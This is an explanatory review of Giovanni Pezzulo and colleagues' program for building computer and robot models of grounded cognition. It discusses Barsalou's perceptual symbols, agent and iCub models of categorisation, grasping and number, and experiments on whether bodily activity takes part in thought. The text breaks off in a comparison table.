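# Giovanni Pezzulo's program for computer models of grounded cognition

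## What did Pezzulo and his co-authors propose?

Grounded cognition is a family of theories in psychology and neuroscience in which thinking depends on perception, action, bodily states and feeling, rather than on a separate central module alone. On this view, someone who thinks about a hammer partly reuses the brain systems involved in seeing and swinging one. In the rival view, dominant in cognitive science since the middle of the twentieth century, concepts are abstract codes, similar to the symbols in a computer program.

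By about 2010 psychologists had many experiments that seemed to support grounded cognition, but few people had turned the theories into working computer models. Giovanni Pezzulo, who studies prediction and goal-directed behaviour at Italy's National Research Council, wanted more such models. In *The mechanics of embodiment* (2011), Pezzulo, Barsalou and colleagues asked what a model of this kind would have to contain. The same six people took up the question again in *Computational Grounded Cognition* (2013).

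Pezzulo's five co-authors came from both psychology and computer modeling. Lawrence Barsalou, a psychologist at Emory University, had proposed one of the leading theories of grounded concepts. Angelo Cangelosi, at Plymouth, built simulated agents and robots that learn words. Martin Fischer, then at Dundee, studied how space and finger counting contribute to people's understanding of numbers. Ken McRae, at Western Ontario, had studied the spatial representations that verbs call up in listeners. Michael Spivey, at the University of California, Merced, tracked eye and hand movements to study decisions as they form.

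### The view they opposed

Pezzulo and his co-authors argued against what they call the "cognitive sandwich", in which perception and action are the bread and cognition is a separate filling. In this view, the senses take in a scene, some process translates it into amodal symbols, rules operate on the symbols, and the result goes to the muscles as a finished command. An amodal symbol is an abstract code that keeps nothing of the format of sight, movement or feeling, and it no more resembles what it stands for than the word "chair" resembles a chair.

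An old question about such symbols, known as the symbol grounding problem, is where their meaning comes from. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine purely by shape, and that people can systematically interpret as being about something. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as your first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry would send you to more characters you could not read, and you would never find out what any of them meant. Harnad argued that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who use it. Attaching a camera to the program does not obviously help, because working out which objects the symbols refer to is most of the job of cognition.

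Harnad took the idea partly from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle also aimed his argument at neural networks, while Harnad's problem concerns only symbolic AI. Harnad thought a hybrid system could solve the problem. The system would keep analogue copies of its sensory input, which would let it tell one horse from another. A learning mechanism, probably a neural network, would filter those copies down to the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys. A name attached to those features would be a grounded symbol, and strings of grounded symbols could describe further categories.

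Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, asked what the amodal symbol contributes in hybrids of this general kind. If the symbol for *dog* means something only because it calls up stored perceptions of dogs, the perceptions supply the meaning and the symbol could be dropped. Barsalou added that nobody had explained how the brain translates perceptions into amodal symbols, or shown that it does.

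In Barsalou's own theory, attention picks out part of an experience, such as a car's wheel or the noise of its engine, and the brain stores a record of the neural activity behind that part. This record, called a perceptual symbol, is schematic and need not be conscious. It can come from movement, emotion or the observation of one's own thinking as well as from the senses. Records of many cars gather into an organised set, called a simulator, which can partly re-create the experience of a car when no car is present. Each re-creation is called a simulation, and it is always sketchy and often distorted. Barsalou holds that the simulator is the concept, and that recognising something as a chair means finding that one's chair simulator can produce a satisfactory simulation of it.

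Critics of perceptual theories had long objected that stored recordings are not enough for thought. A photo of snow and a photo of a ball, for example, do not combine into the concept of a snowball. Barsalou agreed about photos but argued that perceptual symbols differ because they store small components that the mind can recombine and apply to particular things in view. He proposed that abstract concepts come from complex simulations that combine external and internal events.

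Barsalou did not specify in detail how any of this works. His 1999 paper contains no formal statement of the theory and does not explain why attention selects certain features or how the mind computes the fit between a simulation and an object. It also leaves computer implementations to later work. Twelve years later, Pezzulo and his co-authors could find only a handful of such implementations.

### Grounding, embodiment and situatedness

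Researchers had been using "grounded", "embodied" and "situated" almost interchangeably, so the authors began by pulling the words apart. They describe a cascade of effects, from the most general to the most local, and they take their examples from arithmetic because number is the showcase of abstract, amodal thought. (A slight awkwardness is that "grounded" serves them both as the name of the whole field and as the name of the bottom layer.)

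Grounding, in the narrower sense, comes from the physical world that all bodies share. People associate small numbers with low positions and large numbers with high ones. Pezzulo and his co-authors trace this to the fact that piles get taller as things are added. In 2011 they called the association "presumably universal". By 2013 they had dropped "presumably", though they cited the same two studies.

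Embodiment is the influence of a particular body and its habits. The example here is the SNARC effect (spatial–numerical association of response codes), in which people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large ones with the right. The effect appears even when the task doesn't involve size, such as judging whether a number is odd or even. *One and only SNARC?* (Roth, Caffier and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual measure, which subtracts the left hand's reaction time from the right hand's for each number and fits a line through the differences. A downward slope means that the right hand gets faster relative to the left as the numbers grow.

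Fischer reported in 2008 that finger counting alters the SNARC effect. Participants looked at a drawing of two hands and imagined counting on their fingers. According to the summary in *Exploring the interactions among SNARC effect, finger counting direction and embodied cognition*, those who started on the left hand showed a strong effect and those who started on the right showed none. Pezzulo and his co-authors instead describe a weaker effect in right-starters, who presumably learned to place small numbers on the right.

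This is the shakiest of their examples. *One direction?* (2024), which compares number habits across three cultures, lists several later studies and calls the influence of finger counting "largely inconclusive". The use of drawn hands may be part of the problem. Paper questionnaires and online surveys have tended to find that most people start on the left, but when participants in the same finger-counting study were free to count on their real fingers, almost 80% of a Western sample started on the right. If that is the normal habit, finger counting can hardly be the main reason Westerners put small numbers on the left.

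Situatedness is the influence of the present context and task. In a 1993 experiment with only 12 people, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found that participants responded faster to 4 and 5 with the right hand when the numbers ran from 0 to 5, and faster with the left when they ran from 4 to 9. Roth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 200 people and found the shift again. They then tested 300 people on number sets that left out zero and balanced odd and even numbers better, and found that a number's absolute size mattered too. So the tested range affects how numbers map to left and right but doesn't fully determine it. This result is weaker than the one people usually cite, but it fits the cascade rather well, since Pezzulo and his co-authors wanted context to modulate something more lasting.

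### What Ernest and Mary require of a model

Most of the 2011 paper is a dialogue between Ernest, an experimenter who believes in grounded cognition, and Mary, a computational modeller who wants to know how to build it. This format lets Pezzulo and his co-authors raise objections that they cannot fully answer.

Mary asks what would qualify a model as grounded. Ernest's first requirement is that memory, reasoning and language run on modal representations, which keep the format of the senses, movement or feeling. Mary finds these too limited. A visual image of an apple may be enough for deciding how to grasp it, she says, but she asks how it would help with reasoning about the price of apples. Ernest concedes that there is a big gap between the two uses. He replies that the brain does not store pictures, and that knowledge of apples keeps its modal format whatever the mind does with it.

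He also wants models to use several modalities at once, including internal ones such as affect, motivation and reward. These could connect directly or through association areas that act as hubs. Mary suggests giving a robot self-organising maps, which are neural networks that place similar inputs near one another. One map would handle sight, another sound and another movement, and the links between them would strengthen as the robot looked at an object, pointed at it and heard it. She sees no principled way to decide which hubs to include, and Ernest admits that neuroscientists have not settled the matter either.

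Movement is especially important in this scheme because a robot that moves controls what it will sense next, so its representations come to reflect what it can do. *Computational Grounded Cognition* supports the point with a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which cats that experienced the world only passively developed poorer perception.

Ernest next demands that abstract thought grow out of the modal system, through simulation as Barsalou describes it, rather than be separate from it. Mary turns this into a blueprint for a robot. The robot first acts in its surroundings and stores symbols that link what it perceived, what it did and how good or bad the outcome was. Later it thinks by re-enacting those symbols and the bodily strategies that went with them, so its thinking has the same powers and limits as its actions. A single mechanism might then serve memory, categorisation,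 planning and language.

Mary likes the economy of this idea but doubts that it can work as stated. She asks how fast and accurate a simulation must be to be useful, how much computing it would take to run one in real time, and how simulations of different aspects of the same situation merge. She also asks what exactly the system should re-enact, even with every modality in place. Ernest addresses only the last question, suggesting that simulations may automatically replay the content of stored perceptual symbols. Mary replies that this just moves the difficulty to how simulators form. Ernest then turns to Barsalou's idea that a category emerges when attention returns repeatedly to the same kind of thing, but he grants that, to his knowledge, nobody has tested this in a computational model.

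Ernest has a better answer when Mary worries that simulations would be too rigid, mere averages of past experience. He says that a simulator need not replay everything it holds, and that current goals and feelings select what is relevant. She also suspects that re-enactment is limited to the present, and Ernest answers that it can also anticipate what comes next. In an experiment by Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide, listeners who heard "the boy will eat" began looking at edible objects, while those who heard "the boy will move" did not. Imagined movements also follow the same law relating speed to accuracy as real ones. The imagery result is stronger evidence for re-enactment, because a purely amodal system that knew which objects are edible could make the listeners' prediction just as well.

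Abstract concepts remain the hardest case. Ernest suggests that understanding love or fear may draw on knowledge gained by introspection. For symbolic thought in general, he again cites Barsalou, who held that a system with selective attention and the ability to integrate memories by category could go on to combine concepts and make statements about objects. Pezzulo and colleagues more or less acknowledge that this account is unfinished. Later in the paper, they ask what specific mechanisms would carry out each of these operations and leave the question to future modellers.

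The remaining requirement is a realistic link between cognition and the body, the environment and the dynamics of the brain. Spatial navigation may help people to reason about time, for example, so Mary would have a robot learn to navigate first and then build its reasoning about time on that skill. This requirement also counts against a popular design in robotics, in which engineers attach a reasoning module to a sensorimotor module through a fixed interface.

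Ernest notices a paradox. If bodies matter so much, a robot whose body is quite unlike a human one should be a poor model of human thought. Mary answers that it depends on the model's purpose. A crude body is enough for modelling a general principle, such as the idea that perception and action planning depend on each other. To make predictions about people, the modeller needs a body and surroundings that approximate human ones, though Mary admits that it is hard to say in advance how close they must be.

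### Why robots

Neural networks could already learn from sensory patterns, but Mary objects to what happens after learning. In most connectionist models (neural networks used as theories of mind) and most Bayesian ones (which treat thinking as reasoning with probabilities), the senses can shape the system during development. Once the system is running, however, processing takes place in a separate, specialised module that is cut off from perception and action. The abstract rules are still there, hidden in the network's weights. She adds that Bayesian models mostly work on representations that the programmer has defined beforehand.

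Barsalou had made a related point about neural networks in 1999. A network's connections start from small random values, so the internal pattern that comes to represent a given input is arbitrary, and a different random start would produce a different pattern. He objected to how people usually built and interpreted neural networks, but made an exception for grounded ones that use the same units to perceive and to think.

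Mary has more hope for dynamical systems, models that describe thought as continuous change in a brain, a body and surroundings that all act on one another. In these models, cognition never detaches from sensing and moving, and the same mathematics can describe neurons, behaviour and social interaction. She cites a model by Esther Thelen and colleagues of a well-known infant error, in which babies keep reaching for a toy where they found it before, although they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere. But there were few such models of higher cognition, and few of them ran in robots. Their terms, such as "attractor" and "bifurcation", also fitted badly with the language of representations that most psychologists and neuroscientists use.

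Pezzulo and his co-authors cared more about the choice of platform than the choice of mathematics. They wanted modellers of every school to work in cognitive robotics, which means building robots on principles drawn from human and animal cognition, partly to test theories of that cognition. A robot has to perceive, decide and move in one loop, so its builder cannot study attention or memory in isolation. Writing a theory as a program also forces modellers to make it explicit, because a vague theory will not run. They can then implement rival theories and compare them, for instance one in which motor activity contributes to understanding a sentence and one in which it is a by-product.

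Pezzulo and colleagues accepted simple software agents and simulated robots, such as the one in the free simulator of the humanoid robot iCub, when the details of the whole body were not crucial. Physical robots cost more, but they impose the constraints of a complete body and let researchers test whether simulation results hold in the real world.

The 2013 paper makes its case with an engineer's question, "when you build it, does it work?" That is a good test of whether a mechanism is sufficient, but to show that people use the same mechanism, the model also has to match human data in some detail. Ernest recognizes this. He says he found much of the work at robotics conferences inspiring, but he guesses that most of the systems are only "proofs of concept", too coarse to give an experimenter precise predictions. Mary agrees that modellers need to aim at specific abilities and experimental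 results.

### From six challenges to a joint enterprise

The 2011 paper closes with six challenges for modellers:

- explain how embodied cognition could have originated, in evolution and in the individual's development;
- find out whether bodily processes influence thought causally;
- specify when, in the fractions of a second after someone reads a word, its bodily associations become active;
- build symbolic and linguistic operations from modal parts;
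- construct complete agents that act in realistic situations, without losing contact with data from humans and animals;
- create social settings in which robots cooperate, compete and communicate.

Pezzulo and his co-authors acknowledged a tension in their demand for complete agents. A model tailored to one experiment is easy to check, but building a new one for each experiment produces many unconnected models. Yet an experimenter may learn very little from an agent that forages and flees in a simulated world. They hoped that in "5 or 10 years" a journal issue could report success stories.

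*Computational Grounded Cognition* keeps the three requirements and gives the project its name. It also states the theory more boldly, claiming that bodily and emotional processes constitute cognition rather than being optional additions to an amodal core. An emotional state, for example, would be part of categorising and necessary for it. This claim is much stronger than saying that the body influences thought, and so harder to prove.

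Pezzulo and his co-authors also wrote more in 2013 about generative models, which represent how observations arise from their causes and can therefore predict or produce those observations. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's work as evidence that such models can learn useful representations from unlabeled sensory data. They suggest using the models to combine several modalities and to explain how movement or reward might influence perception top-down.

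Most of what was new in the proposals by Pezzulo and his co-authors concerned how modellers and experimenters should divide the work. They argued that modellers should make a "grounded turn" by adopting the main tenets of grounded theories, working increasingly with robots, and respecting psychological, anatomical and physiological constraints at the same time. As this could easily become unmanageable, they suggested one possible order of work, which was to design the overall functions first and add the neural detail afterwards. Experimenters should make models and robots part of the design of their studies, as had already happened with models in neighbouring fields. Neuroscientists routinely analyse their data with reinforcement learning algorithms, and students of decision-making use drift diffusion models, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Those tools spread because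 they were ready to use. Grounded cognition had few equivalents, and Pezzulo and his co-authors accepted that experimenters could not be expected to adopt such models until modellers had supplied some.

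## Did the models they built or cited work?

Pezzulo and some of his co-authors had already built models of roughly the kind they wanted. In *Toward a Perceptual Symbol System* (2006), Pezzulo and Calvi tried to turn Barsalou's perceptual symbols and simulators into a running program, with some advice from Barsalou.

### An agent that follows insects

Their agent moves around a simulated landscape of low hills, among insects that differ in size, colour, shape and path. It can turn its gaze towards an insect and chase it, and small units called schemas control both abilities. For example, a perceptual schema might keep the gaze on anything grey, while the motor schema coupled to it steers the agent towards whatever the perceptual schema is tracking.

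Each schema has a detector, a controller and a forward model. The detector checks whether the schema's feature is present, and the controller sends commands to the gaze or the body. The forward model receives a copy of each command and predicts what the agent should sense next. If the gaze shifts right to follow a grey insect, the forward model predicts what the agent will then see, and the schema compares this prediction with what the agent actually sees.

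The better a schema's predictions match what the agent perceives, the more active the schema becomes. More active schemas send commands more often, so they have more influence on what the agent does. Pezzulo and Calvi took this rule from earlier work on motor control by Wolpert and Kawato. The reasoning is that a schema that predicts well probably suits the present situation. Pezzulo and Calvi treat each schema as roughly equivalent to one of Barsalou's perceptual symbols, except that a schema mainly stores what the agent can expect to perceive if it acts in a certain way.

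The agent learns in three phases. In the first, it explores freely with at most five insects around, and each schema trains separately. The controllers and forward models are small neural networks that learn from their errors. By the end of this phase, the agent can predict where an insect is heading or that its colour will stay the same, but it cannot connect the colour and the direction to the same insect.

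In the second phase, schemas whose activity changes together develop links, and an active schema excites the ones it is linked to. The features of one insect move together, so the schemas for them tend to predict well at the same moments and end up in one cluster. A schema that responds to almost every insect gets only weak links to many clusters and doesn't fully belong to any of them. Pezzulo and Calvi call each cluster a simulator. A simulator has an advantage over a single schema because if a hill hides part of an insect and the shape schema fails, the schemas for colour and movement can make up for it.

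In the third phase, half the insects become prey and half become predators, and the agent gains two drives, hunger and fear. Hunger rises with time and when prey is near, and falls when the agent reaches its prey. Fear rises when a predator is near and otherwise falls. Each drive forms links with the schemas that are active while it is falling, so hunger comes to excite the schemas for following prey, and fear comes to excite those for tracking or avoiding predators. This produces two more clusters, "prey" and "predator", which group the insects by role.

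### What the agent could do

Pezzulo and Calvi started with twenty insects, but their analysis found only sixteen clusters, so they removed four insects that the agent could not tell apart from others. This fits their theory, in which two insects that the agent can follow in the same way need only one simulator. But it also means that they ran the tests on insects the agent could already tell apart.

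They then compared an agent that had completed the first two phases with one that had stopped after the first. Each test consisted of 100 simulations.

| Test | Familiar insects | New insects sharing 75% of features | New insects sharing 50% of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct categorisation, with simulators | 92% | 78% | 65% |
| Correct categorisation, without | 81% | 64% | 48% |
| Prediction error when tracking by gaze, with simulators | 0.14% | 0.24% | 0.37% |
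| Prediction error when tracking by gaze, without | 0.29% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| Prediction error when following, with simulators | 0.17% | 0.25% | 0.43% |
| Prediction error when following, without | 0.31% | 0.33% | 0.61% |

Guessing among sixteen categories would give about 6% correct, so both agents had learned a good deal. In categorisation, the lead of the agent with simulators grew from 11 percentage points for familiar insects to 17 for the least familiar. This fits the idea that linked schemas compensate for one another when some fail. Both agents predicted movement well, and the one with simulators did better in every condition.

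For the third phase, Pezzulo and Calvi measured how well the agent kept its drives down, on a scale where 1 is complete satisfaction. The agent that had learned about prey and predators scored 0.792 for hunger and 0.921 for fear. An agent with the same schemas and drives but without that learning scored 0.632 and 0.756.

So the mechanism worked in its small simulated world, but the designers had built in much of the solution. They supplied the detectors for colour, size, shape and movement, and gave the agent three schemas for each feature. The agent therefore never had to discover which aspects of an insect to attend to, which is one of the questions Barsalou had left open in 1999. The designers also supplied the drives. Because hunger rises when prey comes near, the simulation in effect labels the prey, and the agent has to learn which schemas go with the label. That is useful learning,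 but many simple systems that learn from reward could do the same.

The sixteen categories also depend partly on how the researchers interpreted the results. They identified the clusters with k-means, a statistical method in which the analyst normally chooses the number of clusters beforehand. They don't explain how they arrived at sixteen, or what counts as a correct category for an insect the agent has never met. They did also use k-means on the agent without simulators, so the comparison was at least even.

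Pezzulo and Calvi did not try to match human data, and they built no amodal model for comparison. Both agents used the same modal schemas, so the results show that linking schemas helps, but not that modal representations are better than abstract ones. An ordinary classifier using the same colour and shape detectors might have done just as well.

The most serious gap is that these simulators never simulated anything that wasn't present, which Barsalou's were meant to do. The agent used its forward models only while interacting with an insect, and Pezzulo and Calvi left offline use, such as planning, for a "fourth phase".

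Pezzulo and Calvi published a longer version as a journal article, *Computational explorations of perceptual symbol system theory* (2011), which again tested a system on prediction, categorisation and abstraction. The figures above come only from the 2006 version. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, the simulators in the later study could develop even from partial observations of important events and supported the reactivation of perceptual symbols.

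An older model had already produced a form of replay. For *On The Foundations of Perceptual Symbol Systems* (2003), Joyce, Richards and colleagues trained a neural network on six short videos of a moving liquid that either landed in a container or splashed. The network learned to predict each step from the one before. Given only the first step and then its own predictions, it reproduced the rest of the movement quite accurately. When several videos began alike, its predictions were blurred at first and then moved closer to the right ending.

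Joyce and colleagues also found that the network's internal states separated the sequences by outcome and by direction of flow, which they took as a sign of categories. But they plotted only four sequences, and four points are easy to divide with straight lines. The network had the replay that Pezzulo and Calvi's agent lacked but little else, since it had no body and could not act.

### How a robot learned "grab"

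In Harnad's account of grounded symbols, someone who knows horses and horns can understand "unicorn" from the description "horse with a horn" without seeing one. Cangelosi and Riga (2006), in *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer*, gave this ability to a simulated robot with two arms and four wheels. They call the process grounding transfer because the new word gets its link to movement from words that already have one. Cangelosi had demonstrated it with Harnad and another colleague in 2000, but in a neural network without a body.

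In the first stage, a hand-programmed demonstrator robot performs eight actions, such as closing its left arm or moving forward, and supplies a word for each. The learner has a neural network that takes a word as input and produces forces for its joints. The learner imitates the demonstrator's posture and corrects the network at every time step until the word alone produces the action.

The learner then receives a definition of "grab" as "close left arm" and "close right arm", without a demonstration. It feeds "close left arm", which it already knows, to its network but stores the resulting forces instead of sending them to the joints. Then it feeds in "grab" and trains the network to produce the stored forces. After it does the same with "close right arm", "grab" makes both arms close. The robot learned five words this way and then three more that built on them, such as "carry", which combines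 "grab" with "move forward".

Cangelosi and Riga ran the experiment ten times from different random starting points, and the robot learned all the actions every time. Its final posture was about as accurate for the new words (average errors of 0.05 for the first five and 0.09 for the other three) as for the actions it had copied (0.08). The path it took to that posture was less accurate, especially for words like "carry" that were two steps away from any demonstration.

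This is quite a literal version of what Barsalou proposed, since the robot generates a movement internally, without performing it, and learns from the result. But its learning is narrow. The network's only inputs are words, so it neither sees nor feels the object, and "grab" means closing both arms whether or not there is anything between them. The learner also receives the demonstrator's joint angles directly, whereas a child would have to work them out by looking. Cangelosi and Riga divided the network into separate groups for different joints so that it could combine actions, because earlier work had shown that such tasks needed this division.

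The researchers acknowledged that the robot could not fully combine words, and they planned to add objects so that it could distinguish grabbing a ball from grabbing a book. Stramandinoli, Cangelosi and Marocco, in *Towards the Grounding of Abstract Words*, extended the method to more abstract words on a simulated iCub. They started with words for general actions that have some sensorimotor component, which are still much less abstract than a word like "justice".

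### Grips and numbers

These models showed that a mechanism could work, but Ernest had asked for models that matched particular experiments. One candidate was a 2001 experiment in which Tucker and Ellis had people sort objects into categories, such as natural and manufactured, by making either a power grip (as for an apple) or a precision grip (as for a cherry). People answered faster when the grip suited the object's size, although size was irrelevant to the task.

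Macura, Cangelosi, Fischer and others reproduced the effect in 2009 with a simulated iCub. As Pezzulo and colleagues describe the study, the robot learned to handle a big and a small ball, which stood for natural objects, and a big and a small cube, which stood for manufactured ones. In one task the robot chose a grip by size, and in another by category. The researchers used the network's error in place of reaction time, and the error was larger when the category called for a grip that did not suit the object.

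This matches the human pattern, but error is a weak substitute for time. Any network that has to learn two conflicting grips for the same object can be expected to do worse on it, regardless of its designer's views about concepts. The model also did better with large objects than with small ones, as people do, which is slightly more interesting because the conflict between grips doesn't explain it.

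Other modellers chose different substitutes for reaction time. In a 2005 study that Cangelosi and Riga describe, Tsiotas and colleagues counted how long their agents took to train. In 2010, Caligiore and colleagues counted the time steps that a simulated iCub's controller needed to reach the threshold for starting a movement. This was a better measure because experimenters can check whether a model's response times are wrong. Caligiore, Parisi and Baldassarre (2009) had already proposed an explanation of the compatibility effect in *Affordances and compatibility effects*. In their network, a bias lets the organism choose a grip that the object does not suggest, but the suggested grip still competes and slows the response. An extension of the 2010 model later produced testable predictions about people with Parkinson's disease.

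Number was a harder test because it is abstract. In *An Embodied Developmental Robotic Model of Interactions between Numbers and Space*, Ruciński, Cangelosi and Belpaeme (2011) put an iCub robot through a simple course of development that imitated real-world cultural biases. The robot came to associate numbers with space. *Computational Grounded Cognition* cites the model as an implementation of the SNARC effect that uses linked maps for different modalities, much as Mary had suggested.

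The modellers gave the robot experience that already favoured one direction, so it is not very surprising that it learned to arrange numbers that way. The model does show that such experience can be enough, which is helpful given how doubtful the evidence on finger counting has become. It is less clear what the body adds, since a network without one might learn the same association from the same biased experience.

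In 2011 Pezzulo and his co-authors called many of the existing models "preliminary investigations that do not derive precise predictions" and said that modellers had yet to address most cognitive abilities, including reasoning and memory. That seems fair, although Caligiore's work on grips was already more precise than the rest.

### After 2011

Much of the later robot work on number also used the iCub. De La Cruz (2014), in *The iCub learns numbers*, reported that learning number words in order, together with finger positions, helped the robot build an initial representation of number. The study compared the physical robot with its simulated version, one of the checks Pezzulo and his co-authors had recommended. But each finger position usually differs from the last by one raised finger, and an abstract code with the same structure might have helped as much.

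In *A robot that counts like a child*, Pecyna, Cangelosi and Di Nuovo (2020) had an iCub robot count real items while pointing at them. They trained a deep neural network on images from the robot's cameras and signals from its joints. This left much more for the robot to learn than the hand-made detectors of 2006 did.

In *Thinking With Your Body*, Morse, Belpaeme and colleagues also used a physical iCub robot to replicate two developmental psychology experiments designed for children and to model how spatial biases affect categorisation. Linda Smith, a co-author, runs a laboratory that studies children's cognitive development, so the paper was the kind of collaboration between modellers and experimenters that the program called for.

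*"Conscious" Multi-Modal Perceptual Learning for Grounded Simulation-Based Cognition* (2020) presents a new implementation of Barsalou's theory. It combines a cognitive architecture called LIDA with variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from it. Once trained, such a network can also produce new examples from codes alone. This makes it a natural candidate for a simulator, since it can both take in a perception and generate one when nothing is there. The system has many of the properties that Barsalou attributed to perceptual symbols, but this is easier to achieve than predicting how people behave.

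Pezzulo and his co-authors had hoped for success stories within "5 or 10 years", and the ten years ended in January 2021. By then the robots had clearly improved, but the theory had advanced less. The 2020 implementation was still motivated by an "urgent need" for computational accounts of Barsalou's ideas, almost the same complaint that had started the program. The models also remained mostly separate, each made for one skill or experiment, and they mostly dealt with things that a robot can see, grip or count.

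The work on finger counting probably comes closest to the comparison of rival theories that Mary wanted. But fingers that help a robot learn numbers may play no part in its later arithmetic.

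## Does the body take part in thinking, or only react to it?

Bodily activity often accompanies human thought, but it may play no part in the thinking. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza developed this doubt into a general objection in *A critical look at the embodied cognition hypothesis* (2008). When people read "kick", the part of motor cortex that controls the legs becomes active. But readers may first find the word's meaning in an amodal code, and activity may then spread to the motor system simply because the two are connected.

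Mahon and Caramazza also drew on evidence from brain damage. Some patients with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name one and say what it is for. Mahon and Caramazza thought that sensory and motor information enriches an abstract concept, so a person who lost that information would still have a concept of a hammer, but a poorer one.

Most of the evidence for grounded cognition fits this account as well as it fits Barsalou's. In the typical experiment, researchers present a word and measure the bodily activity that follows. Grounded theorists expect this activity because they think it is part of the thought, while amodal theorists expect it because they think the thought sets it off. Timing gives only limited help in deciding between them. Pezzulo and colleagues stressed that motor areas respond to action verbs within about 150 milliseconds,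 which is too early for deliberate imagery, but activity can spread between connected brain areas faster than that. Caramazza (2014) reported that researchers still disagreed about whether such findings supported embodiment or had no bearing on it. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of Embodiment* (Masson, 2015) introduced another debate on the question, between Mahon and the psychologist Arthur Glenberg.

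Pezzulo and his co-authors called the objection that the body only reacts to thinking powerful, and admitted that it could explain most of their evidence. They replied that connections in the cortex usually run both ways, so it would be odd if activity spread from thought to the motor system but never back. If movement and perception also change how people think, they argued, then thinking cannot be purely abstract.

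The first half of this reply is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow. Any amodal system needs input, and a calculator responds to its keys without calculating in finger movements. Mahon and Caramazza called their proposal "grounding by interaction", which suggests influence in both directions. Showing that the body influences thought would therefore refute the idea that thinking happens in a sealed-off module, but not the idea that concepts are amodal and the motor system can affect them. To refute the second idea, someone would have to show that thought fails, or loses some of its content, when the bodily part is missing.

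### Pushing from the body's side

The best-known experiment in this direction used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held near the head briefly alters activity in the brain area beneath it. In *Functional links between motor and language systems*, Pulvermuller, Hauk and colleagues (2005) stimulated the arm or leg area of the left motor cortex while people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Stimulating the arm area made people respond faster to arm words such as "pick" than to leg words such as "kick", and stimulating the leg area reversed the order. Neither sham stimulation nor stimulation of the right hemisphere produced the difference, so the coil's click and tingle cannot explain it.

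This is good evidence that the motor system can influence word recognition. But the neuroscience blog Talking Brains (2008) explained the result without grounded concepts. The concept of kicking could be stored in one group of neurons and the program for kicking in another, connected group. Stimulating the program would then partly activate the concept, so the person would recognise the word sooner. The task is also rather shallow, since you can tell that "kick" is a word without thinking much about kicking.

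Neuroscience News' *Motor Cortex Contributes to Word Comprehension* describes a later study that added a task requiring people to process meaning. The researchers stimulated the primary motor cortex of 28 volunteers within 200 milliseconds of each word's appearance and concluded that this area contributes to comprehension. The added task answers the complaint about shallow tasks, but the blog's explanation would also fit this result.

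Experiments on perception gave similar results. In *Visual motion interferes with lexical decision on motion words* (2008), Lotte Meteyard and colleagues had people make the same word-or-not decision with moving dots in the background. People responded more slowly to words like "rise" and "fall" when the dots moved the opposite way, but only when the motion was so faint that they could barely detect it. With clearly visible motion, the effect appeared in people's errors instead. Earlier work had also found that barely visible motion disrupts tasks more than obvious motion does, which makes the restriction to faint motion less suspicious. People are also unlikely to have used deliberate strategies when they could barely detect the motion.

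*Exploring the automaticity of language-perception interactions* reports an experiment in which people saw motion words before visual motion. They responded faster and more accurately when the word matched the motion. The only brain area that responded differently to matches and mismatches was the left middle temporal gyrus, which the researchers regard as a conceptual area rather than a sensory one. So words and perception may influence each other after visual processing.

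### Eye movements and the tumour problem

Pezzulo and his co-authors wanted evidence from reasoning as well as from single words, and found it in a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a tumour with lasers, but a beam strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

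Michael Spivey, one of the six co-authors, and Elizabeth Grant tracked people's eyes as they studied a diagram of the problem. They reported in *Eye Movements and Problem Solving* that people who solved it looked more at the skin around the healthy tissue, and that their gaze crossed the skin more often. In a second experiment, Grant and Spivey highlighted the skin in the diagram, and the proportion of people who found the solution rose from about a third to two thirds.

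*Computational Grounded Cognition* describes this second experiment as inducing the eye movements that accompany insight. But Grant and Spivey manipulated the picture. Highlighting the skin hints to people which part of the diagram matters, and such a hint should help any reasoner that can see.

Laura Thomas and Alejandro Lleras came closer to testing the movements themselves. They interrupted people's work on the problem with an apparently unrelated task, following characters around the screen. The characters led some people's eyes in and out across the skin and other people's eyes elsewhere. The first group solved the problem most often, and participants said they noticed no connection between the two tasks. The Beckman Institute (2007), where Lleras worked, presented the result as evidence that eye movements can influence thought as well as reflect it.

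Two years later, the same researchers found that people benefited from moving their attention in the right pattern even when their eyes stayed still (Thomas and Lleras, 2009, *Covert shifts of attention function as an implicit aid to insight*). Xing, Rong and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of the Embodied Guidance in the Insight Problem Solving*, also concluded that people did not need to move physically. Watching someone else's gaze may be enough. In *Using another's gaze as an explicit aid to insight problem solving*, researchers showed 150 people recordings of another solver's eye movements, and Xing and colleagues cite this work as showing that such patterns can guide people to the answer.

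These results show that where people attend affects what they work out, which few people on either side would deny. Grounded theorists can still count the results in their favor, because attention is closely tied to the control of eye movements, but amodal theories have always included attention too.

Experiments with the hands have a different weakness. Xing and colleagues also asked 92 students to correct matchstick equations by moving one match in each. Students who first drew a horizontal line with each hand solved more than students who did nothing. No group made an unrelated gesture, though, so the benefit may have come from moving at all, or from drawing something that looks like a matchstick.

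*Moving arms* (Werner, Raab and Fischer, 2018) had better controls. (Fischer is another of the six co-authors.) Participants moved an arm to the left or right and then solved a problem about pouring water between jars, which they could do by adding or subtracting. In two studies, with 53 and 50 participants, the movements influenced which method people chose. The samples were small, with only 12 to 15 people in each group of the first study. Two earlier studies from the same line of work used a different movement and found no such effect. Both methods were correct, so the arm movement affected people's preferences, not their ability to solve the problem.

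### What a model could settle

Mary's idea of comparing rival models could help answer this question. In her "causal" model, all processing uses modal representations. In her "epiphenomenal" model, a separate amodal system does the processing and merely activates the motor system. Researchers could remove the motor part from each model to simulate a brain injury, then compare the models' predictions with human data.

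Two models would not be enough, because the amodal system might also receive activity from the motor system. For the word "kick", three designs make different predictions:

| Design | Stimulate the leg area | Remove the leg area |
|---|---|---|
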